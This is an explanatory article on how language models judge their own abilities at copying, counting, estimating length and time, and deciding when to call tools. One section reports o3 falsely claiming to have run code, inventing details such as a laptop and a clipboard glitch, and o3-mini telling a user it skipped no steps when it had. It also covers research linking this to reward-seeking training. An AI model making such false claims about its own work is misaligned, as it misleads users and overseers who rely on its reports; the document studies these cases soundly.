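Such a test would have to control for length. On the fitted curve for GPT-5.4, three-digit products are nearly always right and five-digit products nearly always wrong. On a test with equal numbers of both, a model could get an AUROC of about 0.99 by predicting success on every three-digit product and failure on every five-digit one. Those predictions would be useful, but they wouldn't distinguish right from wrong answers among products of the same length. On four-digit products alone, where GPT-5.4 would be right about two times in three, predicting by length would give an AUROC of 0.5.

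## Copying, reciting and counting over long texts

Copying a passage, like multiplication, becomes less reliable as the input gets longer. A model copies a passage that is in its input, such as the Gettysburg Address pasted into the conversation, and recites one that it has to produce from what it learned in training. When copying, the model has every token available, so it fails by losing its place or making small slips that add up. Recitation can fail because the model never learned the whole passage, and the model has no original to check its words against.

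### How small errors add up

Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It gets two tokens in a row right with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and 1,000 in a row with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 37%. The same calculation for other lengths and accuracies gives these chances of a perfect copy:

| Accuracy per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
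|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To copy 1,000 tokens perfectly 95% of the time, a model can average only one error in about 19,500 tokens. A model that took its accuracy on single tokens as its chance of copying a long passage perfectly would be far too confident.

Real errors are not independent. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models copy decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 into Python code. The models included every number in 41% of the runs with 100 numbers, but in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b included every number in 99% of its runs with 100, so at a constant error rate it should have done so in about 97% of its runs with 300, rather than none.

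The setup may have caused part of this collapse. The best runs of the larger gpt-oss-120b contained 269 of the numbers when given 300 and 271 when given 500. These nearly equal totals look more like the result of a cap on output length than an accumulation of errors. Haque and colleagues suspect a cap but could not confirm it. A cap wouldn't explain why 45% of the runs with 300 numbers contained none of them, though software that cut the input short might.

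### Losing the place

A model can copy by position, finding the 500th token of the source to write the 500th token of the copy. It can also copy by context, looking in the source for the last few tokens it wrote and writing the token that follows them. Copying by context works well on ordinary prose but fails when the text repeats itself. Someone who copied "banana" by matching only the last two letters would find "na" twice, once followed by an "n" and once at the end of the word, and could not tell whether to stop.

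Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that models use a mixture of both methods. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made from two different symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. They deliberately chose repetitive strings, so these results are weak evidence of how well models copy a letter or an article. In another test, they repeated a short block up to 1,000 symbols and then changed some of the symbols at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

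Transformers usually encode how far apart two tokens are, but the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the passage. Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row after each line break, so that a token and its copy are in the same column. After training on shorter strings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model using this scheme copied 62% of the longest test strings correctly, while an otherwise identical model using the usual scheme copied none correctly.

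More ordinary material also causes trouble. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific papers, code and random keys, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. They then trained the models further on examples of each task. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after:

| Text | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Ministral-8B before | Ministral-8B after |
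|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 16.3 | 96.5 | 19.2 | 98.6 |
| Scientific passages | 77.2 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 92.4 |
| Code | 80.4 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 99.6 |
| Random keys | 67.2 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 98.0 |

The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 56% on contracts. That task also required finding the right clause and putting it in a set format, and a little training nearly solved it, so most of the failures were probably not copying errors. The random keys test copying more directly. In one of them, Qwen3-8B changed a capital P to a lowercase p and copied everything around it correctly.

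Zhang, Gao and colleagues also compared the score the model gave the right token with the score of the closest alternative. Correctly copied tokens mostly scored much higher than the alternative, while errors clustered where the two scores were nearly equal. A small add-on that adjusted the scores in these close cases raised average accuracy across three models from 51.9% to 70.3%. A narrow margin is a useful warning, but like the low probabilities in multiplication, it comes too late to help the model decide whether to attempt the task.

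### Reciting from memory

Training does not store a separate copy of each text, so a model may be able to reproduce word for word a passage that appeared thousands of times in its training data, but only the gist of one that appeared once.

A model may know a famous passage and still recite it slightly wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) lists a model's possible continuations of a well-known sentence near the end of *The Great Gatsby*. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, or about one in seven, slightly less than the 14.8% for a version with a single edit. The first seven versions on the list were all within three edits of the original, and their probabilities add up to 52%.

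Whether a model can recite a text therefore depends on how strict the test is. Predicting the result would also require information about how thoroughly the model learned that passage, which the model can't look up. Developers also train chatbots not to reproduce long stretches of copyrighted text, so a chatbot's claim that it can't recite a novel may reflect that training rather than a prediction of its ability.

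None of these studies asked the models beforehand whether they could copy or recite the text, and few published tests seem to do so.

### How far models can count

Counting the letters in a word involves a short string that a model may have seen many times. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested much longer strings of identical items. They asked each model to count the a's in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", starting with a single a and adding one at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it is right more often than not.

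To find a model's capacity, they divide its results at the length that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on lengths 1 to 12 except for an error at 7, and wrong on lengths 13 to 20 except for a lucky correct answer at 15. Its capacity is 12, because it is right on 11 of the 12 lengths up to that point and on only 1 of the 8 after it. The first error would be a poor measure, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model gave correct answers at greater lengths.

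All 205 models that yielded a clear result eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, and five repeats that started near that limit gave values from 328 to 341. In those repeats, Fable's accuracy fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% by 345. Most models answered almost perfectly over a long range of counts, then their accuracy fell over a span of about a tenth of their capacity.

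The limit moves when the symbol or the separator changes. These are the capacities of five models on different versions of the same task:

| Model | a, commas | α, commas | 汉, commas | a, spaces | a, section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
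| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |

Two measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so only the large differences are informative. The number of tokens per item explains hardly any of these. Fable 5 was not part of this comparison, and its figure of 317 is for the letter "a" with commas.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning did not change the median capacity, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Written steps help when they can refer to a particular place in the input. But a model that has written "150" must then find the 151st a, and nothing distinguishes it from the 150th. Copying such a sequence also fails beyond a certain length. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied it exactly up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. With longer sequences, Gemini left out blocks of items and Claude repeated some.

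The written reasoning often did not show where a count came from. In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the number did not follow from the reasoning. One model wrote that it had checked its count several times, but it showed no work and answered 36 when there were 37 items. Another stopped its tally at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct.

### Why the limit is hard to foresee

A model that can count 50, 100 and 300 items has good reason to expect that it can count 350. A gradual decline in accuracy would give it some warning on shorter sequences, but Fable gets almost none. The model also can't learn its limit from its training text, which was mostly written before it existed and describes other models. Even a close predecessor's limit can mislead it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of about 620 and its successor, Opus 4.7, had one of about 157, so Opus 4.7 would have overestimated itself fourfold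 if it had learned the older figure. A model that knew its limit for a's and commas might still be wrong about its limit for section signs.

An abrupt limit like this is hard to guess, but a model that has learned it from its own results could use it to make good predictions without counting the items exactly. A rough estimate would be enough. If Fable could tell 400 items from 200, predicting success below 317 and failure above it would nearly always be right, and only sequences close to the limit would be hard to predict.

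Some evidence suggests that models have such a rough estimate. Dai and Fan used linear probes to read the count from the internal states of six open models. Beyond each model's capacity, the count read from an early layer still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the count read from the last layer fell. They did not ask any model to predict whether it would count correctly.

### Counting characters to break a line

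Language models can track the length of a line well enough to predict where it will end. Much of their training text, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width, so predicting a line break requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped text at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was placing the breaks correctly with high probability.

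To wrap the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, a model has to break the first line after "Four score and seven years ago our". That line has 34 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would make it 42. Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line, compares the total with the width of earlier lines to get the space remaining, and compares that space with the length of the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Haiku's internal count with a different one, Haiku changed its decision about whether to break the line.

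This is good evidence that a model can have usable information about characters even though it reads tokens. But the count is approximate. A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in it, yet a set of probes trained to predict the exact number was typically off by about five characters. If those errors followed a bell curve, the nearest whole number would be right only about 8% of the time. The model may hold a more precise count than the probes could read, but even an imprecise count is often enough to tell whether a word fits.

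Older models did very badly when asked how many words they had written. In *Can I understand what I create?*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 100 paragraphs of set lengths between 50 and 149 words. In a separate conversation, they showed it each paragraph and asked for the word count. Its answer matched the requested length in 3% of cases. GPT-4 may have written the wrong number of words, miscounted them or both. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

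The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not conflict. They suggest why a model may be unable to report a count that it uses. As with Haiku's addition, a model can learn to break lines in the right place without learning to state its count. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count from Haiku's internal state, its predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Haiku apparently used the count for little else in that text, though the researchers did not ask it how many characters a line contained.

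Dai and Fan found a similar separation in models asked for the number. When they changed the count that their probe read at the end of the prompt, the answer stayed the same, but changing it at every item in the sequence shifted the answer in three of the six models.

### Estimating the length of an answer

Models also have to judge whether a long answer will fit within their output limit. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Context* using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095. Six reasoning models had to write out every move. Some gave up on the larger puzzles, explaining that the answer would be too long. Giving up for this reason accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures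 but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute this to models overestimating how many tokens they need. When a model's reasoning included concerns about length, its estimate was 24% too high on average, and otherwise it was 19% too low. But the models made these estimates after they had answered, so the figures measure how accurately a model estimates the length of a finished text and can't establish that a wrong forecast made it give up. A model that had written only part of a solution may also have estimated the length of the whole solution.

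The two Claude models were right to give up on the twelve-disk puzzle. Igbinedion and colleagues describe all the puzzles as within the models' limits, but by their own figures a move takes about 25 tokens in Claude's tokenizer. Twelve disks therefore need about 102,000 tokens, and the two models could write at most 64,000. The ten-disk solution takes about 26,000 tokens and would have fitted.

The other models needed only about 13 tokens for the same move, so a model can't safely assume that token counts it has read for another model apply to itself. A typical move, such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C", has 31 characters. OpenAI's rule of thumb of four characters per token gives about 8 tokens for this move and about 33,000 for the twelve-disk solution. A Claude model that relied on this rule would conclude that the solution fits, when it needs three times as many tokens.

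## The code o3 said it had run, and what models learn from text about computers

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In these tests o3 had no tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run a program, and it made up further details when they questioned this. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation that began when a user asked for a random prime number.

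o3 gave a number, and when the user challenged it, said there was overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. Pressed further, it said it had checked the number with SymPy, a mathematics library for the programming language Python. It also showed the program's supposed output, including how long the run had taken. The number turned out to be divisible by 3. o3 still didn't admit that there had been no program, and said it had typed the number incorrectly. The program had found a real prime, it claimed, but a clipboard glitch had garbled it, and the original was gone because o3 had already closed the interpreter.

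o3's wrong number is easier to explain than its claim to have run a program. Only about one in 230 numbers of up to a hundred digits is prime, so a model that writes down plausible digits for a long number will nearly always produce one that isn't prime. o3 could have caught the error by adding up the digits, because a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is.

In other conversations, o3 said it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a case in which o3 said it had miscopied a number by hand because the number ran over more than one line on its MacBook Pro's screen.

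Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations, some held by people and others by an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that played the user and tried to draw out false claims. Using its analysis tool, Docent, Transluce found 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT, and 352 cases in which o3 invented detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. These counts don't show how often ordinary users would see such claims, because the agent was trying to elicit them. The comparison between models is more useful, and it showed that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did.

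The released o3 made similar claims. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a 2025 post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, collects reports from users. When one user was looking for a place to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm the details. When another asked for the sources of a scholarship statistic, o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions.

### Transluce's explanations

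Transluce suggested several causes. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer can reward guessing, and writing out what a program would print may have helped o3 get some training problems right even when no program ran. It may also have learned to work with tools that Transluce's tests had switched off. Finally, OpenAI removes a model's chain of thought from the conversation after each answer, so when a user asks how o3 found a number, o3 can see the number but not the reasoning behind it, and has to guess.

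OpenAI's system card for o3, the safety report released with the model, gives some support to the explanation about missing tools. According to the card, o3 uses Python and web search within its chain of thought, so "I ran the code" would often have been true in training. But no version of o3 had a laptop, and the user who wanted oatmeal was using the released version, so switched-off tools can't be the whole cause.

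The loss of o3's chain of thought between answers fits the prime-number conversation well, because o3 invented most of the details in reply to follow-up questions. It would not explain a first answer that claims to have run code. Letting o3 keep its reasoning between answers would test this explanation. If it is right, o3 should then invent fewer details.

The system card also shows that o3 made more claims than its predecessor, o1, when answering questions about people. It answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 16%. OpenAI did not know the cause. A general tendency to make more claims could partly explain the invented programs, though claims about people differ from claims about a model's own actions.

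Later research gives some support to the reinforcement-learning explanation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examined o3 at several points in a reinforcement-learning run. They took two copies of the model from each point and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that the model's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not finish the task without it. The two copies behaved much alike early in the run, but by late in the run a copy's honesty depended heavily on which documents it had read.

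The tests show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. However, these versions of o3 had no safety training, and none of the tests involved invented programs.

### A factoring task for o3-mini

OpenAI hides o3's full chain of thought, so we can't tell from the prime-number conversation whether o3 had registered that no program ran. Halstead and Westover found a case that reveals more about a smaller model, o3-mini. They showed it a short Python program that factors a number by trying every divisor from 2 upwards. They told it to carry out the program exactly as written, with no shortcuts, and then say whether it had skipped any steps.

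The number was 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407, so the program would try 1,860 divisors before finding the first factor. A comment in the code wrongly implied that the number was prime. According to the reasoning summary shown in ChatGPT, o3-mini made some quick checks, settled on an answer, noted that it had skipped steps, and then decided to tell the user that it had skipped none.

The model got two things wrong. It couldn't find the factors, but it had the information it needed to answer the question about skipped steps. Halstead and Westover say they chose the example because it is so blatant, though o3-mini often gave the same false assurance. When they removed the comment, o3-mini still almost always called the number prime, but it claimed much less often to have tried every divisor. They suggest that the comment made the model more confident that a full run would have given the same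 answer.

Halstead and Westover trace the behaviour to deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train these models to reason about written rules. During the reinforcement-learning stage, the grader receives the model's answer but not its reasoning. It can't distinguish a model that followed the user's instructions from one that only claims it did, so the false claim can score higher than an honest admission. They also consider a more innocent explanation, that the model may have taken the absurd request to check about 2,500 divisors by hand as an invitation to play along.

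To decide between these, they compared o1 with o1-preview, which had not gone through that stage. o1 made more false claims in all five versions of the prompt. This fits their explanation, but the models may also differ in other training, and the percentages in their summary don't match their table. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to deal with such cases by training models to report when they have taken a shortcut or broken an instruction.

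### Authors with laptops

Rewards for false claims could explain why o3 invented something, but not why it invented a laptop and a clipboard. Those details probably came from its training text. A person who writes in a forum that they ran a script usually did run it, on a computer they own.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop this idea into a general theory. A language model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, most of them human. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant that users talk to. This assistant keeps some human traits. For example, when someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

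The same could happen with spelling. People can see the letters in a word and have no reason to mention it. A person who writes "I counted again and there are two" has looked at the word again, but learning to write that sentence doesn't give a model access to the letters.

Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would be evidence against the theory. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" seems to qualify, and Marks and colleagues discuss it as a difficulty. They answer that a character can't know more than its author. If a novelist thinks water boils at 50°C, the scientist in the novel will think so too. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any inhuman mistake can be explained as a lack of ability.

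Transluce's comparison provides a stronger objection. The GPT models had also learned from text by people with laptops, yet the o-series models more often claimed to have used a code tool. Human text can explain what the invented stories were about, but the difference in how often models told them must have another cause, and reinforcement learning is the most obvious candidate.

Estimates of time allow a more exact test, since people and language models work at very different speeds. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks and then timed them:

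| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o guessed far too high, as they would if they had based their estimates on how long people take. The two smaller models guessed too low, and their estimates had no clear relation to the actual times. But GPT-5 doesn't seem to have copied human times directly. One task, programming a kind of cache, took 9.4 seconds. Six times that is still less than a minute, and most programmers would need much longer. GPT-5 may have learned that it works faster than a person, but not how much faster.

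GPT-5 also seems to have judged how long tasks take by how hard they are. Garikaparthi assembled 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two. The test is small, and some of the differences are slight. For example, the cache task finished only 0.7 seconds before an easier logic puzzle.

Newer models still tend to guess too high. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimated how long they would take on tasks such as programming and web research. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, so the models were not just imitating human forecasts, but they could have been imitating the times that human work actually takes. A test would be to ask a model how long a skilled person would need for the same task. If that estimate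 was close to the model's estimate for itself, human working times would be the likely source.

After a task, the same three models estimated how long it had taken much better when the record of their work contained information about time. Without that information, the typical error was about 5 times as large for Sol, 2.5 times for Astra and 1.9 times for Fable. The models probably worked out the duration from the record, since they have no internal clock.

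No amount of accurate text could completely solve this problem. The time a model takes depends on the hardware and the load, and some companies offer the same model at different speeds. Garikaparthi points out that none of this appears in the prompt.

### Exact machines and printed results

In manuals, textbooks and science fiction, computers calculate quickly and don't make mistakes. A language model that has learned it is a computer program might infer that it calculates exactly too. The computer it runs on does exact arithmetic, but uses it to compute scores for the next token. That gives the model no direct way to multiply two numbers in a prompt.

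Models draw on text about machines when they write as assistants. Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active inside a model while it talks to a user. In another test, Claude Opus 4 was given an opening for its reasoning that mentioned a secret goal. It went on to name the goal as making paperclips, which comes from well-known stories about dangerous AI.

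Neither example involves arithmetic, and the time estimates count against this explanation. If models based their self-estimates on the computers in their training text, they should underestimate how long they will take. A fairer test would have a model predict its success at multiplication twice, once as itself and once in the role of a careful human working without paper. If text about exact machines causes overconfidence, the second prediction should be lower. Equal predictions would count against the explanation, as would equal overconfidence about tasks that computers aren't known for doing well.

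Learning from text written by people could explain why a model underestimates its speed, and learning from text about computers could explain why it overestimates its accuracy. Because these two explanations together can account for an error in either direction, each needs its own evidence.

Another possible cause is the way text presents results. A Python tutorial typically shows a command and puts the result on the next line:

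| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Command | print(4738 * 6291) |
| Result | 29806758 |

The computer did the work between the two lines and left no record of it. Training rewards a model for predicting the second line from the first, just as it rewards predicting "Paris" after "the capital of France is". The model learns what a result looks like and where it appears, even when it can't compute the result. o3's invented output, complete with timings, is the kind of text this training would produce.

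Bai and colleagues' results support part of this explanation, since their small models trained without written steps gave products that looked right but had wrong middle digits. However, the experiment tested only whether the models could multiply and did not ask them what they had done.

If missing work were the main cause of invented programs, practice in writing out steps should reduce them. The o-series models had far more of this practice than the GPT models, yet they more often claimed to have used a code tool. This counts against missing work as the main cause, though missing work may still explain why the invented output looked so convincing.

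### Text about other AI systems

The text about language models in a model's training data mostly describes its predecessors, so the model may describe itself as having their abilities. This could explain why a model denies having a tool it has, or claims a weakness it no longer has. It can't explain o3's claim to have a MacBook, because earlier chatbots didn't have laptops either.

Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model on statements about an AI system changed how the model behaved. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on documents describing a coding habit it supposedly had during tests. The model then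 took up the habit in situations it classified as tests.

In these experiments the researchers repeated one clear claim many times. Ordinary text about AI covers hundreds of systems and is full of contradictions, so its effect on any one belief is likely to be weaker. To measure this effect, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with reports of a famous weakness in its training text and one without. If both copies underestimated themselves equally, the reports would not be the cause.

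### Training on first-person replies

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to testing whether text can change a model's willingness to answer. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a psychological theory that a few core beliefs people hold about themselves shape how they react to everyday events. The researchers used "belief" to mean only a consistent pattern of responses and did not claim that models experience anything.

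Wu and colleagues picked six such beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to events such as a late bus. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and the reactions almost never named the belief. Wu and colleagues then trained six versions of each of ten open models, one for each belief.

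They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to choose from for each situation. On the kinds of question the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

The training also affected answers to unrelated factual questions. Versions trained on the "incapable" replies chose "I don't know" more often than versions trained on the "capable" ones, by 7 to 16 points. Without that option, the two versions got about equally many questions right, so the "incapable" one did not know less. When both versions knew the answer, the "incapable" one was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to say it didn't. It was also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

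Wu and colleagues also tested whether it matters whose reactions the text describes. They presented the same sentences in four ways and measured how far each moved the answers to the questionnaire, in percentage points:

| Model | Model's own replies | Another person's thoughts | Entries in its own thought record | Examples on a worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
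| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

Training on the model's own replies had the strongest effect, but training on text about somebody called Sam had about three-quarters of that effect or more. Text about others can therefore influence how a model answers questions about itself. The reverse was also true, since training changed how the models judged other people.

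The experiment is limited as evidence about arithmetic because none of the replies concerned calculation or tools. The training also told the model to be an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed that instruction or replaced it with one for a normal assistant, the shift shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The figures for "I don't know" compare two trained versions, so we can't tell from them whether one became too timid, the other too bold, or both. In Gemma, the other negative beliefs had more than half as much effect on "I don't know" as "incapable" did, so a generally gloomy tone may explain part of the result there.

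Even so, the experiment shows that a model's willingness to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same. If a few hundred remarks about daily life can cause this change, the much larger amount of first-person text in a chatbot's training, including apologies and assurances, may cause it too.

### "Looking Inward"

The explanations based on training text suggest that a model's only information about itself is what it has read. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argued in *Looking Inward* that models can also have information about themselves that did not come from their training text. The models they tested are now old, but their experimental design is still useful.

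Researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour. A model might have to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and, in a separate conversation, predict the second character of its completion without using a chain of thought. If it would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u".

Before any special training, models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and tested them on kinds of question that were not in the training. They also trained each model on examples of the other's behaviour. If a model only learned patterns from the examples, the other model should have learned them equally well. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

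| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one being more capable. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35% accuracy. Binder and colleagues also gave the trained GPT-4o further training that changed its behaviour but included no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

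This is good evidence that a model can know things about itself that it didn't learn from text about it. The model probably works out internally what it would write and then reads off the second character, as Binder and colleagues suggest. That would give it access to its answer but not to how it arrived at it, so the result is compatible with Claude giving a false account of how it adds.

The method is also limited because a single forward pass can work out one word but not a long text. The models could not predict the length of their response or the tone of a film review they would write. A multiplication with written steps is also a long text, so a model would need something else to predict whether it will get one right, such as a record of past results.

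Binder and colleagues explain what they mean by introspection with the example of a model that truthfully states it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication answers, another model could have drawn the same conclusion from them, so the statement is probably not introspective. Without such corrections, it could be. A true statement is equally useful to a user in both cases, but one that comes from text will not change when the model's ability does.

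Llama had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. After training, it predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

### When the weakness is out of date

Most of the errors described so far are overestimates, but text can also lead a model to underestimate itself. Since 2024, many articles and posts have said that language models can't count the r's in "strawberry", and later models were trained on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 got every letter-counting question right in Halimeh and colleagues' test. If it told a user that language models can't count letters, it would be repeating a claim that was mostly true of earlier models but is wrong about Haiku 4.5.

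The evidence that models make this mistake is mostly indirect. The Pangolin experiment shows that a model can adopt a trait from descriptions alone, and Wu and colleagues show that a model can decline questions it is able to answer. Neither study measured what models say about letter counting. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to estimate its chances of success on "strawberry" and on an equally easy task that nobody has written about. If old articles are responsible, the estimate should be too low only for "strawberry".

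The statement "I can't count letters" can also be true of a model in one setting and false in another. GPT-5.4 mini nearly always miscounted the r's in "raspberry" with reasoning switched off, but never with it on. A model that has learned the statement without learning that it depends on the setting has no basis for judging whether it applies.

A model may correctly say that it reads tokens and not letters, then wrongly conclude that it can't count the letters in a word. It can often recall the spelling, write it out and count. A user who knows about tokens will probably accept the model's conclusion anyway, since it sounds modest and well informed.

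Developers are also most likely to fix famous weaknesses. ChatGPT eventually learned to answer the "strawberry" question. Some models count letters separated by section signs far worse than letters separated by commas, but hardly anyone has written about this. A model that judged itself by what people write about AI would therefore underestimate its ability to answer the "strawberry" question and could overlook any trouble it has with section signs.

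Anthropic's old instruction that Claude should number the letters before counting them is a better way to write about a weakness, because the advice is useful whether or not the model needs it. Training a model to apologise for being bad at counting would be riskier. If Wu and colleagues' result carries over to assistants, training on a few hundred such apologies could make the model less willing to answer questions unrelated to counting.

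## Deciding when to use a calculator

A model with a calculator does not need to be good at long multiplication, as long as it uses the calculator when its own answer would be wrong. This requires predicting its own failures. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into parts that researchers can measure separately. True need is whether the model fails a task without help, and perceived need is whether it reports needing help. The benefit of a tool call is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it, which can be negative.

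In an invented example, a model faces 100 multiplications:

| | Says it needs help | Says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the calculator | 15 | 25 |
| Right without the calculator | 5 | 55 |

Without a calculator, the model gets 60 problems right and 40 wrong. It signals that it needs help on 20 problems, 5 of which it would have solved anyway. If it calls the calculator on those 20, and the calculator always leads to the right answer, it gets 75 problems right. It still gets 25 wrong that a call would have fixed. ChatGPT's voice mode also missed a useful call when it did not hand the question about "seventeen" to a stronger model.

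A model that called the calculator every time would get all 100 right, with 60 unnecessary calls. Whether that is wasteful depends on the price of a call. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the rule that a call is worthwhile if

chance of success with the tool − chance of success alone > cost of the call ÷ value of a right answer

If each call carries a penalty equal to 5% of the value of a right answer, a perfect calculator is worth using only when the model's own chance of success is below 95%. With no penalty, it is worth using even when that chance is 99.99%, so frequent calls alone don't show that a model underestimates itself.

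The rule also assumes that the model uses the calculator correctly. But the model can enter the wrong expression or misread the result, and so get a problem wrong that it would have got right alone.

### Seven models with a calculator

Wu, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open models under three conditions: without a calculator, told to use one, and free to choose whether to use one. Separately, they asked the models whether they needed help, without saying what tool was available. The first task had 1,319 school word problems, with the original numbers replaced by large ones. The second had 1,000 products of several numbers with up to four digits each. The third asked for the squares of 1,000 numbers with 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average.

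The models could write at most 512 tokens. Squaring a 22-digit number by long multiplication takes 484 single-digit products, so the limit allows about one token for each. Models that can write at length, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, have multiplied longer numbers than other models have, so the true need for a calculator in this test partly reflects the token limit.

These are the percentages of problems each model got right alone, and of problems on which it called the calculator when free to choose:

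| Model | Word problems: right alone | Called | Products: right alone | Called | Squares: right alone | Called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
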